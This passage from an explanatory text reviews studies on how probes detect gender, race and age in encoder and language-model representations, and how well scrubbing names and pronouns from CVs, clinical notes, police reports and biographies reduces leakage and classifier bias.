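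To find out which kind the probes relied on, Barrett and colleagues trained them on the original Twitter collection and tested them on other data. The table shows the results for the encoder with no removal step.

| Test data | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| New authors from the same collection | 67.9% | 56.8% |
| Same collection, with the demographic labels shuffled | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Tweets by 100 other users | not tested | 50.9% |
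| Another set of tweets, labelled by crowd workers | not tested | 51.6% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 50.9% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The probes still worked on unseen authors from the original collection, but their accuracy fell to about chance on all other data. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the leakage was specific to one sample and would not bias the model's decisions on new data. They also asked 28 people to guess the author's gender for the tweets that ten separate probes had labelled correctly and most confidently. On a scale from 1 (certainly a man) to 9 (certainly a woman), men's tweets averaged 4.68 and women's 5.69, a difference that was not statistically significant.

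The probe's failure on new datasets is strong evidence against treating one probe score as a general fact about an encoder. It is weaker evidence that the encoder's vectors contained no information about gender and age in the new texts, because Barrett and colleagues did not train a new probe on the blogs or the reviews. Koppel and colleagues' fiction classifier had also failed on non-fiction, where a classifier trained on non-fiction did well, so a probe trained on the hotel reviews might have succeeded too.

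A change of genre is a weaker explanation for the gender probe's failure on the two other sets of tweets, because their genre was the same. Barrett and colleagues didn't test the age probe on a second set of tweets, so a change of genre could explain its whole drop. The good result on new authors may also be less reliable than it looks, because the 10,000 test tweets came from only about 25 people if the 436 users contributed evenly.

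They did not retest race, which had by far the strongest leakage. Dialect spellings should carry over between sets of tweets better than whatever the gender probe had found, but neither paper tested this. The researchers wrote that their result does not show whether the original datasets are biased, or whether other models trained on them would be. They also did not overturn Elazar and Goldberg's main finding, that a method for removing attributes during training did not always remove them.

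### What a sound probe needs

The dispute shows why it matters to test probes on unseen authors and a second dataset. A probe can also succeed by memorising, and *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much. The paper studies probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors of ELMo, an encoder from 2018. Its control task gives every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, and the word keeps that label wherever it appears. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. The proposed measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

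A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on a control task with random labels, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A neural-network probe with one hidden layer scored about the same on parts of speech, 97.3%, but 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The second probe could have memorised nearly everything, so its high score on parts of speech is poor evidence about the encoder. Hewitt and Liang found that probes with very few hidden units were more selective and nearly as accurate, while dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

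*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks, which test how well a probe learns random labels, as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy. A weakness of this baseline is that it assumes the encoder contributes nothing to the control score. An encoder whose vectors make words easy to tell apart also makes random labels easier to learn, so a high control score partly reflects the encoder. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model itself instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

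When a demographic probe memorises its training data, it usually memorises individual people. If tweets by the same 436 people are in both the training and the test data, a probe can learn to recognise the writers and recall the gender of each. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a control that could be adapted to check for this. The study probed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. To test whether its probes only recognised how far along a step was, it gave all the steps at one position the same random label and measured how well a probe could learn those labels. A researcher could similarly give each author a fixed random label. A probe that predicts these labels must be recognising individuals. It would do no better than chance if all the test authors were new, so testing on unseen people is the simplest safeguard.

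The last condition is balance on the main task. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, work with image vectors, but their argument applies equally to text. Suppose a representation contains nothing except the answer to the task, for example whether a tweet is positive. If positive tweets come mostly from one group, a probe can still predict the group by way of the answer. Let β be the share of one group with a positive label minus the share of the other. The task label alone then gives an AUC of

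½ + |β| / 2.

In Elazar and Goldberg's unbalanced data, β was 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so a probe could have reached an AUC of 80% from a vector with no demographic information beyond the sentiment label. They avoided this by training and testing the probe on balanced data. He et al. recommend calculating the AUC separately for each task label and averaging the results. An overall AUC above the maximum possible from the label alone shows that the vector contains additional information about the group, but an AUC below that maximum does not show that it contains none.

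Chen and others (2024) reported that linear probes on Meta's language model Llama-2-Chat could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation with 94% to 98% accuracy, and took this as a sign that the model builds a picture of its user. For comparison, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained simple classifiers on counts of words and letter sequences from the same conversations, without using a language model.

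| Attribute | Probe on the language model | Word and letter counts | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 25% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 50% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 33% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 33% |

The counts did about as well, so the probe scores are not evidence that the model infers anything about its users beyond what is in their words. The users were also simulated by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, which were instructed to play someone with a given attribute. When Garg trained classifiers on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested them on the others, accuracy fell to 76% for gender and 88% for age, because the classifiers had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes.

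Garg's criticism matters a great deal for understanding how the model works. It is less reassuring to a developer who has withheld gender, because a decision model could use gender whether the encoder inferred it or passed on the words that reveal it.

### Probes on current models

Probes on recent encoders give very uneven results, and much of the variation comes from explicit markers left in the text. Isley and colleagues' probe identified the gender of unseen applicants to a graduate programme almost perfectly. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) got similar scores from multilingual E5-large, an encoder that represents each text as 1,024 numbers. They had 12 language models write stories and news items about people in 18 occupations, then probed the vectors for the main character's gender. All the texts by one model about one occupation stayed on the same side of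 each train-test split, to stop the probe from relying on that model's habits. The AUC was 99% to 100% in English, French and Chinese. The researchers treat this only as a check that the probe works, because they took the gender labels from the same texts.

They then deleted the characters' names and the obvious gender words from a balanced subset of 200 texts for each combination of language and genre. In English, the AUC fell to 63% for stories and 77% for news, and in Chinese to 67% and 65%. In French, it stayed at 99% and 96% because French adjectives and nouns also mark gender. So most of the near-perfect score in English came from markers a developer could find and delete, though the probe still did better than chance without them.

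*It's How You Ask* trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. The probes identified the gender of the name signed at the bottom of a message with a score of at most 0.717, and between 0.61 and 0.68 in most layers. They identified whether the message used wording associated with women or with men with a score of 0.988. The wording also affected the model's answers, while the sign-off names had no effect.

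The demographic signal is weaker still with real users. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on Gemma and Llama models to predict the demographics of users in two conversation datasets. The probes generally beat both random guessing and always choosing the most common group, but only in some of the later layers. Kimi, another language model, was asked to infer the users' demographics from the conversations and beat the most-common-group baseline only for gender and English proficiency.

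In the most careful recent test, *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital discharge notes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The prompt contained the note but not the patient's race field. They trained probes on 20,000 notes to predict recorded race, then tested them on 2,500 notes from other patients. The five racial groups were equally represented, so chance accuracy was 20%.

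The probes identified race about 23% of the time from the model's vector for the last word of the prompt, which it uses to start writing the summary, and about 32% of the time from the average of the vectors for all the words in the prompt. Averaging keeps a little of every cue in the note, whereas the last vector mainly has to support the next word. The researchers suspect that the cues include other illnesses, medication and social history. Systems that search or sort documents often store the average, so companies are more likely to keep the vector that reveals more. A classifier using only word counts from the doctors' own summaries did about as well as the probe on the averaged vector, with 32.8%.

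A probe on the last-word vector predicted recorded gender correctly 76.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Clinical notes routinely call a patient "he" or "she", so the vector kept only part of the gender information in the text. All the notes came from one hospital's records, where race is an administrative category that staff may enter inconsistently. Liu and colleagues therefore do not claim that the percentages would hold elsewhere.

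## How much demographic information survives the deletion of names and pronouns

Much of the demographic information a probe detects in ordinary English text comes from names, pronouns and titles. Deleting them reduces what the probe can detect but rarely hides the attribute completely. After deletion, probes recover almost nothing from some documents but reach an AUC above 80% on others. Part of that variation comes from scrubbing that missed some markers.

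### How developers scrub a text

The simplest tool is a word list. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* merged two public lists of gendered words, including "actor", "brother" and "sorority", and used search patterns that also caught forms such as "she's" and "mothers!". It replaced every male word with its female counterpart instead of deleting it, which kept the sentences grammatical and made all the letters seem to describe women.

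Some lists of words to delete come from the data. To remove race from nurses' notes, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, trained a classifier to predict race from single words, read through the words it relied on most, and deleted those that named a race, such as "African-American", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White".

Word lists work badly for words with several meanings. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) point out in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* that "black" in a police report may describe a person or a car, and "Will" may be a name or a verb. Name recognition software uses the surrounding words to work out which words are names.

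Automated tools often fail to remove every name from a document. California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from a police narrative without names, races or skin colour, and Walia and colleagues built a tool called bc2 to remove them. They tested it and several others on 1,067 real police reports, counting a report as a failure if any name remained. Microsoft's Presidio, which relies on recognising names and other identifiers, failed on 71.3% of the reports, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter failed on 66.6%. An older tool of their own, which combined search patterns with name recognition, failed on 95.5%, though they had not customised it for each police department as its design intended.

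The best results came from language models. bc2 uses GPT-4.1 to replace each name, race, physical description and precise location with a placeholder, and rejects the output if too much of the other text has changed. It left a name in 2.1% of reports. Its first version missed abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman. Walia and colleagues found such gaps in the same reports they used for the final test, which they acknowledge may make bc2 look better than it is.

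A language model can also rewrite a text instead of masking words. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, used two models in a loop. The first tries to infer the writer's personal attributes from the text, and the second uses those inferences to rewrite the revealing passages. The first then tries again on the new version.

The test used Reddit comments by 426 people, with labels for eight attributes such as age, sex, occupation and location. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked names and other identifiers. Rewriting the comments with the method reduced this to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Simple paraphrasing barely reduced accuracy, and when the rewriter did not receive the first model's inferences, accuracy ended up about 10 points higher.

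Rewriting works better because many clues are not names. One person wrote about walking over to see the "left shark" after their final exams. The comment names no place, but the shark was a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona. Rewriting hides broad facts less well. After three rounds, GPT-4 still guessed the writer's country correctly 46.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the city. It also guessed that someone discussing lipstick shades was a woman after the rewriter had removed every statement of her sex. GPT-4 had no training on rewritten comments, so a classifier trained on thousands of them might do better.

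### One CV, step by step

Here is an invented CV:

> Laura Bennett, LinkedIn name laura-bennett. Systems analyst at a Boston hospital since 2019; organised training for 40 staff. Earlier jobs as a waitress and a receptionist. BA in computer science, Wellesley College. Chair of the women's coding society. Spoke at the Grace Hopper Celebration, 2018. Maternity leave 2021–22. Interests: ballet, baking.

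| Step | What it removes | What still suggests a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Match the applicant's own name | "Laura Bennett" and the LinkedIn name | Everything else |
| Recognise other names | "Grace Hopper", if the software takes it for a person | "waitress", "women's", "maternity", the college, the hobbies |
| Apply a word list | "waitress" becomes "server", "maternity" becomes "parental", "women's" disappears | "Wellesley College", "receptionist", a year's parental leave, the hobbies |
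| Delete hobbies | "ballet" and "baking" | "Wellesley College", "receptionist", a year's parental leave |
| Rewrite with a language model | The college becomes "a liberal arts college", the leave becomes "career break", and "receptionist" becomes "office work" | "organised", the career break |

Wellesley is a women's college, so the first four steps do very little to hide the applicant's gender while its name remains. After the last step, the CV reads: "Systems analyst at a Boston hospital since 2019; organised training for 40 staff. Earlier jobs in hospitality and office work. BA in computer science from a liberal arts college. Chair of a coding society. Conference speaker, 2018. Career break 2021–22." Only weak clues to gender remain, but an employer can no longer tell that the applicant went to a selective college or spoke at a major conference.

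### German CVs written by language models

For their German CVs, Leininger and colleagues combined 30 job-matching profiles with 40 names, ten for each combination of male or female and German or Turkish, and had several language models write a CV for each pair. After scrubbing the CVs, they trained a simple classifier on word counts to predict the gender of the name, with chance at 50%. They tested it on CVs from profiles it had not seen and repeated this with 30 random splits.

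| Model that wrote the CVs | Gender: accuracy | Gender: AUC | Ethnicity: accuracy | Ethnicity: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini) | 82.5% | 90.0% | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 91.5% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion parameters) | 67.0% | 75.4% | 50.0% | 50.3% |

For ChatGPT's CVs, the classifier used only about five words on average. The most useful was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which all three models used more for women. For men, ChatGPT tended to write "Fachmann", which the scrubbing had merged with the female "Fachfrau" into one neutral form. The merged form still indicated a man because the women's CVs had "Fachkraft" instead. Since so few words account for the leakage, a developer might remove much of it by merging "Fachkraft" too.

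Accuracy in predicting ethnicity was close to chance throughout, at only 56.6% even for the largest Qwen model's CVs. The few words that helped included "Muttersprache" (mother tongue), usually in a line listing Turkish as the applicant's native language. Ethnicity may be easier to detect in real German CVs, because the models worked from identical profiles and the applicants could not differ in the schools, clubs or neighbourhoods that real people mention.

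The gender result has the same limitation. Generated CVs may reflect stereotypes that the model associates with a name, and real women may describe themselves differently. Real applicants' CVs could therefore reveal more or less about gender. The finding does apply to people who have a chatbot write their CV, because the chatbot can add a gender cue that they would not have written. Leininger and colleagues suggest leaving the name out of the prompt.

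### CVs with identical language skills

In the Singapore study by Tan and colleagues, the line about languages was almost enough on its own to reveal ethnicity. They added that line first when testing which details a language model relied on, so they could not tell how much the other details would have revealed without it. To measure this, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 20 CVs for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. Every version listed English as the only language. One version of each CV had no ethnic cues, and the other 30 had a short passage about community work, activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. The cues came in three strengths, from explicit to subtle.

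Nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) classified each CV as one of the five groups or as undetermined. On average, they named the intended group 75.7% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five. With explicit cues, all nine were right every time. With subtle cues, their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%. The lowest score is below chance, which can happen when a model declines to name a group or keeps choosing the wrong one.

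Deleting the languages line does not hide ethnicity if the rest of the CV describes someone's community life. But both studies used cues the researchers chose to suggest a group. When Tan and colleagues showed all the details to 32 volunteers, they identified gender with an F1 of 0.96 and ethnicity with an F1 of 1.00. The explicit cues in such experiments are obvious to anyone, and the subtle ones are probably a better guide to real CVs.

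Chen and Xiao also used their CVs to test a common format for bias audits, in which a model chooses the better of two candidates. When they did not allow ties, the models mostly chose whichever CV came first. In one comparison, non-Anglo candidates were selected at only 39% of the rate of Anglo candidates, which an auditor would normally take for severe discrimination. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs, and the gap disappeared. Ties could hide a slight preference, but when the models scored each CV separately out of 100, any effect common to the minority groups was less than 0.13 points. The models could often identify a candidate's background, but it had no detectable effect on their scores.

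### CVs and recommendation letters by real people

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, started with 709,000 CVs from applicants to eight American IT firms, along with the applicants' self-reported gender. Men and women tend to have different jobs, which would make it easier for a classifier to predict gender, so they paired men's CVs with women's that had the same degree level and field of study and similar skills and experience. This left 348,000 CVs, half of them by women. They then removed gender information from the CVs in stages.

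| Removed from the CVs | Classifier | AUC for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 85% |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 78% |
| The above and words such as "waitress" | Word counts | 75% |
| The above and hobbies | Word counts | 75% |
| The same | BigBird | 82% |
| The above and the 1,000 most revealing features | BigBird | 78% |
| The above and the 10,000 most revealing features | BigBird | 72% |
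| The above and the 40,000 most revealing features | BigBird | 54% |

BigBird, a neural encoder for long documents that can use word order and context as well as vocabulary, recovered much of the demographic information that word-count models lost after scrubbing. Isley and colleagues got a similar figure with a newer encoder on graduate applications, where the AUC fell from 99.6% to 81.3% after a language model neutralised names, pronouns and other markers.

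Some of BigBird's success came from incomplete scrubbing. The words it relied on most included "his", "brother", "actress", "mom" and "lady". They also included "ballet", even though Parasurama and Sedoc had used a Wikipedia list to delete hobbies. "Hopper" and "grace" were also near the top, presumably from the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing. The word "organized" and the college name "wellesley" also pointed to women.

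The 54% in the last row probably overstates the effect of deleting 40,000 features. Parasurama and Sedoc trained BigBird once, with those features in the text, and then removed them only from the test CVs. A classifier trained on the stripped CVs could have learned to use whatever remained. A separate model that predicted callbacks did worse once the AUC for gender fell below about 70%, so heavy deletion also removed job-relevant information.

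The recommendation letters revealed much less about gender. Before the researchers changed the gendered words, DistilBERT, a small neural encoder, identified the applicant's gender almost perfectly. Afterwards its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on women and on men) was 57.3%, where chance is 50%. Words such as "delightful" and "humanitarian" were associated with women, and "combat" and "humble" with men.

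The study also reports an overall accuracy of 63.3% and describes it as well above chance, but always answering "man" would have been right more often, because 69% of the letters were about men. Accuracy was also misleading in a later test, in which the researchers also masked the words that the classifiers relied on most. The accuracy of another model, Llama 2, rose from 61.2% to 69.0%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 56.3% to 50.0%. The model evidently no longer detected any gender cues and labelled nearly everyone a man.

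### Nurses' notes and police reports

Classifiers could still predict patients' race well from scrubbed nurses' notes. Adam and colleagues used notes on 28,032 patients at a Boston hospital and 29,807 at a New York one, all self-identified as Black or White. In the New York data they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names that were proxies for race. Their best classifier distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 83% in Boston and 78% in New York. After they deleted the 25 most predictive words for each group from the Boston notes, the AUC was still 73%.

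Many of the clues to a patient's race were medical. "Sickle", "asthma" and "htn" (hypertension) were associated with Black patients, who have higher rates of those illnesses. "Pale", "reddened" and "bruising" were associated with White patients. This worried the researchers because nurses should record bruises on everyone, and staff may be missing them on darker skin. Other clues were social. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a "husband" for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients.

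Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to judge the race of patients from ten scrubbed notes. They were right 54% of the time and said they were guessing completely on about three-quarters of their answers. This is weaker support than it appears for the study's claim that models can detect race where experts cannot, because the researchers deliberately chose four notes that a model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about. A model would have done little better than the physicians on those ten. The best classifier also had all of a patient's notes, about 24 per person in Boston, while the physicians judged each patient from one. The result does suggest that a person checking a single scrubbed note would not notice how much it reveals about race when combined with the patient's other notes.

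Police reports contain different proxies. Walia and colleagues took 1,445 reports, each with one arrested person whose race was recorded, and estimated how well someone could tell White from non-White people within the same county. They had another language model, Grok 4.3, rate how strongly each kind of clue in a report, such as names, clothing, vehicles or neighbourhood, suggested a non-White person. For each form of redaction, they then predicted race from the ratings of the clues it would leave in, rather than training a classifier on redacted text.

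With all the clues, the AUC was 82.1%. Without the ones that California law covers, it was 70.2%. bc2 also removes locations, hair and eye colour, which brought the AUC down to 62.7%. The alleged offence, county demographics and a few structural features of the report gave 52.9% on their own. bc2 therefore removes about 43% of the signal above that baseline that remains after the legal redaction. These figures assume that the redaction catches everything it is supposed to and that the ratings cover every useful clue, and the confidence intervals for the two forms of redaction overlap slightly. Walia and colleagues chose to leave some clues in place, such as a victim's words in African American English, because they think the prosecutor needs an accurate account.

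### Why the results differ

| Scrubbed documents | Attribute | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| American CVs | Gender | AUC 75% to 82% | 50% |
| Recommendation letters | Gender | Balanced accuracy 57% | 50% |
| Generated German CVs | Gender | AUC 65% to 92% | 50% |
| Generated German CVs | Ethnicity | AUC 50% to 58% | 50% |
| Constructed Australian CVs | Ethnicity | 76% correct | 20% |
| Nurses' notes | Race (Black or White) | AUC 78% to 83% | 50% |
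| Police reports | Race (White or not) | AUC 63% to 70% | 50% |

How hard it is to hide gender or race depends more on whether people writing that kind of document have reasons to mention things that correlate with the attribute than on which attribute it is. Nurses describe skin and list illnesses, so their notes reveal race. Applicants list their colleges and clubs, which can reveal gender. The letters were all for applicants to the same training programme in anaesthesiology, so the referees probably praised much the same skills in everyone. In the German CVs, the way the models handled names affected the words for a job much more than anything related to ethnicity.

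Longer texts should leak more, since they contain more cues, but the studies do not isolate the effect of length. Liu and colleagues, who used one discharge note per patient, recovered race much less well than Adam and colleagues, who pooled each patient's notes. But Liu and colleagues also had five racial groups instead of two, which makes the task harder. The New York patients had about 119 notes each, five times as many as the Boston patients, yet their race was slightly harder to predict, perhaps partly because neighbourhoods and hospitals were also deleted from their notes.

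Too little training data can also make scrubbing look more successful than it is. Walia and colleagues trained a classifier on the vectors that an OpenAI encoder computed from their unredacted reports, and its AUC was 67.3%, far below the 82.1% from the rated clues. Because the explicit markers were still in the text, they concluded that 1,445 reports were too few for the classifier to learn from. There were 8,992 recommendation letters and 348,000 American CVs, which may account for some of the gap between those results. A company that tests its scrubbing on a thousand documents could therefore find little leakage, then train its decision model on enough documents for the model to pick up the cues that the test missed.

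## Whether classifiers trained on scrubbed text are fairer

Scrubbed text usually still reveals something about gender, but applicants care more about whether a decision model trained on it treats women and men alike. The standard benchmark for measuring this is a collection of online biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built for *Bias in Bios* (2019).

### Predicting occupations from biographies

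The researchers searched sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name, "is a" and a job title. After removing duplicates, they had 397,340 English biographies from 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The median length was 72 words. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, cut the first sentence because it names the job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. In one invented example, the classifier should predict "nurse" from text about a degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes.

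A recruiter might use such a classifier to search the web for candidates. The labels are the job titles in the biographies, so they don't reflect past recruiters' prejudices the way hiring decisions might.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared three ways of representing a biography:

- **Word presence.** Each word in the vocabulary gets a 1 if it occurs in the biography and a 0 if it does not.
- **Averaged word vectors.** The representation is the average of ready-made vectors for the words in the biography.
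- **A neural network.** It starts from the same word vectors, reads the text in both directions, and gives each word an attention weight. The weights add up to 1, and words with larger weights contribute more to the final vector.

They trained each classifier once on the full text and once on scrubbed text. To scrub a biography, they deleted the person's first name and eleven words: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". Words such as "mother", "husband" and "women" stayed in.

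### Smaller gaps at almost no cost in accuracy

For each occupation, the researchers subtracted the true positive rate for men from the rate for women. They then calculated how closely these gaps followed the percentage of women in each occupation.

| Representation | Correlation, full text | Correlation, scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Word presence | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
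| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

A high correlation means that the classifiers recognise people best in jobs that many people of their gender do. Scrubbing reduced the gaps while accuracy stayed roughly the same, but the gap was still very large for some occupations. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the reduction contradicts earlier examples in which removing sensitive attributes did not make a model fairer.

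The modest fall in the correlations understates the improvement, because a correlation measures the pattern of the gaps, not their size. If scrubbing had halved every gap, the correlation would not have changed.

The researchers also tested how much the classifiers trained on full text relied on the markers. They removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the other markers, so that "she" became "he". This changed the predicted job for 5.5% of biographies with the word-presence classifier, 12.2% with the averaged-word-vector classifier and 4.6% with the neural network. Some of the changes followed stereotypes. Among the female rappers whom the word-presence classifier recognised only after the swap, 14.7% had originally been classified as models. Most predictions stayed the same, though, so it is unsurprising that deleting the markers left much of the gap in place.

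### How a gap compounds an imbalance

Surgeons illustrate why the correlation matters. Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, and the word-presence classifier trained on full text recognised 54.5% of them, compared with 71% of the men. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would find about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men, so women would be 11.6% of the surgeons it found.

Bayes' rule gives the general result. If π is women's share of an occupation, their odds among the correct predictions are

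[π / (1 − π)] × (TPR for women / TPR for men),

where TPR is the true positive rate. For surgeons this is 0.171 × 0.768 = 0.131, which corresponds to a share of 11.6%. Whenever women are the minority and have the lower true positive rate, their share falls. The same applies to men in occupations where they are the minority.

The effect grows if each round of selection feeds the next. If recruiters drew each new pool only from the surgeons the classifier had found in the previous one, and its true positive rates stayed the same, women's share would fall to about 9% after the second round and about 1% after the tenth. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a similar simulation with their neural network, letting the gap change with women's share, and the imbalances also grew over ten rounds. The simulation has no newcomers and assumes that the classifier alone decides who stays, so it indicates the direction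 of the effect but is not a forecast. The gaps still followed the imbalances after scrubbing, so scrubbing would slow this process but not stop it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues connect their result to the idea in political philosophy that people have a duty not to compound earlier injustices. On this view, using the classifier compounds an injustice if women are rare among surgeons because of past discrimination. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) studies a related loop, in which developers repeatedly train language models on model-written text, and tracks the gaps across the same 28 occupations.

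### What scrubbing left behind

Classifiers trained on scrubbed biographies still have different true positive rates for women and men in the same occupation, which suggests that the biographies differ in more than the deleted words. If those words were the only difference, then after scrubbing any classifier would have the same true positive rate for both groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose that women and men may describe themselves differently or specialise in different things within an occupation.

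To test this, they trained new classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed text. They used the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies of each gender and took 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each, so a classifier could not do well just by guessing the person's job. The word-presence classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% by chance.

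To find out what the occupation network used instead of pronouns, they first identified the words that received the most attention from the gender network, which were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". They then compared how much attention these words received from the occupation networks trained on full and scrubbed text. The network trained on scrubbed text gave "women" more weight in every occupation. The shift was similar but smaller for "husband" and "wife". Redundant encoding would lead one to expect this, because without "she" the network gains more from the next best cue.

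But attention to "women" does not prove bias, because the word can be legitimate evidence of someone's job, as in the biography of a doctor who specialises in women's health. The network also attended to it in occupations with little or no gap in true positive rates, so using a gender cue does not necessarily make those rates unequal.

In another test, the researchers ran the network trained on scrubbed text on biographies with pronouns. It gave "she" much more attention than the network trained on unscrubbed text did. The pretrained word vectors had presumably placed "she" near words like "woman", so the network could use it without having seen it in training. A developer who scrubs only the training data and then uses the model on ordinary biographies could therefore bring back the signal that scrubbing was supposed to remove.

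### Scrubbing with a pretrained encoder

A pretrained encoder contains far more information about gender than a table of word vectors does, so scrubbing the task data might achieve less. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested this in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* with RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT. They fine-tuned it on the original biographies, on scrubbed ones, and on a subsample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. They repeated each run ten times and used a test set balanced in the same way. By their description, scrubbing removed "husband" and "wife" as well as names and pronouns.

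| Training data | Accuracy | Sum of the 28 gaps | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.1% | 2.39 | 0.76 |
| Scrubbed | 85.1% | 2.02 | 0.70 |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 86.1% | 1.60 | 0.32 |

A sum of 2.39 means an average gap of about 8.5 percentage points per occupation, ignoring its direction. Scrubbing still reduced this pretrained model's average gap by about a sixth, to 7.2 points, and balancing the data reduced it by a third, to 5.7 points.

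The ranking changed when Orgad and colleagues froze the fine-tuned encoders and trained a new final layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. For the encoder trained on balanced data, the sum of the gaps rose to 2.16 and the correlation to 0.70, which erased most of the improvement. For the encoder trained on scrubbed data, the sum stayed at 1.99. Orgad and colleagues also measured how much a probe could compress a list of everyone's gender, where a factor of 1 would mean that the probe didn't help. The compression factor was 4.1 for the original training data, 3.6 for the balanced data and 1.7 for the scrubbed data. Scrubbing had thus changed the encoder itself, while balancing had mostly changed the final layer. The difference matters to a company that reuses one fine-tuned encoder for several tasks.

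Scrubbing did not help when Orgad and colleagues left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a classifier on its vectors, as some developers do. The sum of the gaps was 3.09 without scrubbing and 3.15 with it, and accuracy fell from 82.4% to 80.7%. They describe scrubbing only the training data, so the test biographies may have kept their pronouns. If so, RoBERTa would still have encoded those pronouns in its vectors, and a developer who also scrubbed the test data might get better results.

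### Where the bias comes from

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, asked whether a fine-tuned model inherits its bias from pretraining or learns it from the task data. They also used RoBERTa and the biographies, but scrubbed the text in every run, so they could not compare scrubbed and unscrubbed biographies. For each occupation, they divided the true positive rate for women by the rate for men.

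Altering the pretrained model hardly changed the pattern of bias across occupations. Replacing RoBERTa's weights with random ones, which removed everything it had learned in pretraining, and training it only on the biographies lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the resulting pattern of bias had a correlation of 0.93 with that of the pretrained model. A method for removing gender from RoBERTa's vectors before fine-tuning also left the pattern almost unchanged, and male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to be recognised. The ratio was about the same for De-Arteaga and colleagues' word-presence classifier on full text, but the models are too different for the comparison to show the effect of scrubbing.

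The make-up of the fine-tuning data was a much better predictor. An occupation with 10 percentage points more women had a ratio about 6.5% higher in women's favour, after adjusting for how strongly the pretrained model linked the job with "she". Steed and colleagues therefore expected that balancing the number of women and men in each occupation would reduce the bias, but it had little effect. Bias across occupations before balancing had a correlation of 0.94 with bias afterwards.

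This seems to contradict Orgad and colleagues, who found that balancing worked better than scrubbing. One possible reason is that their text still had pronouns. Balanced data teaches a model that pronouns don't help predict the job, but scrubbing had already removed the pronouns from Steed and colleagues' data. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) repeated the experiment with BERT on scrubbed biographies and also found that balancing made little difference. The pronoun explanation is still uncertain, because Orgad and colleagues also used a balanced test set and measured differences instead of ratios.

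Steed and colleagues also found that scrubbing works only if the model has not been pretrained. This finding comes from a different task, detecting toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Words for some groups, such as "gay", appear disproportionately often in toxic comments, so classifiers tend to flag harmless comments that mention them. The researchers removed mentions of 50 such terms from the training data, which they describe as dropping the comments that contained them.

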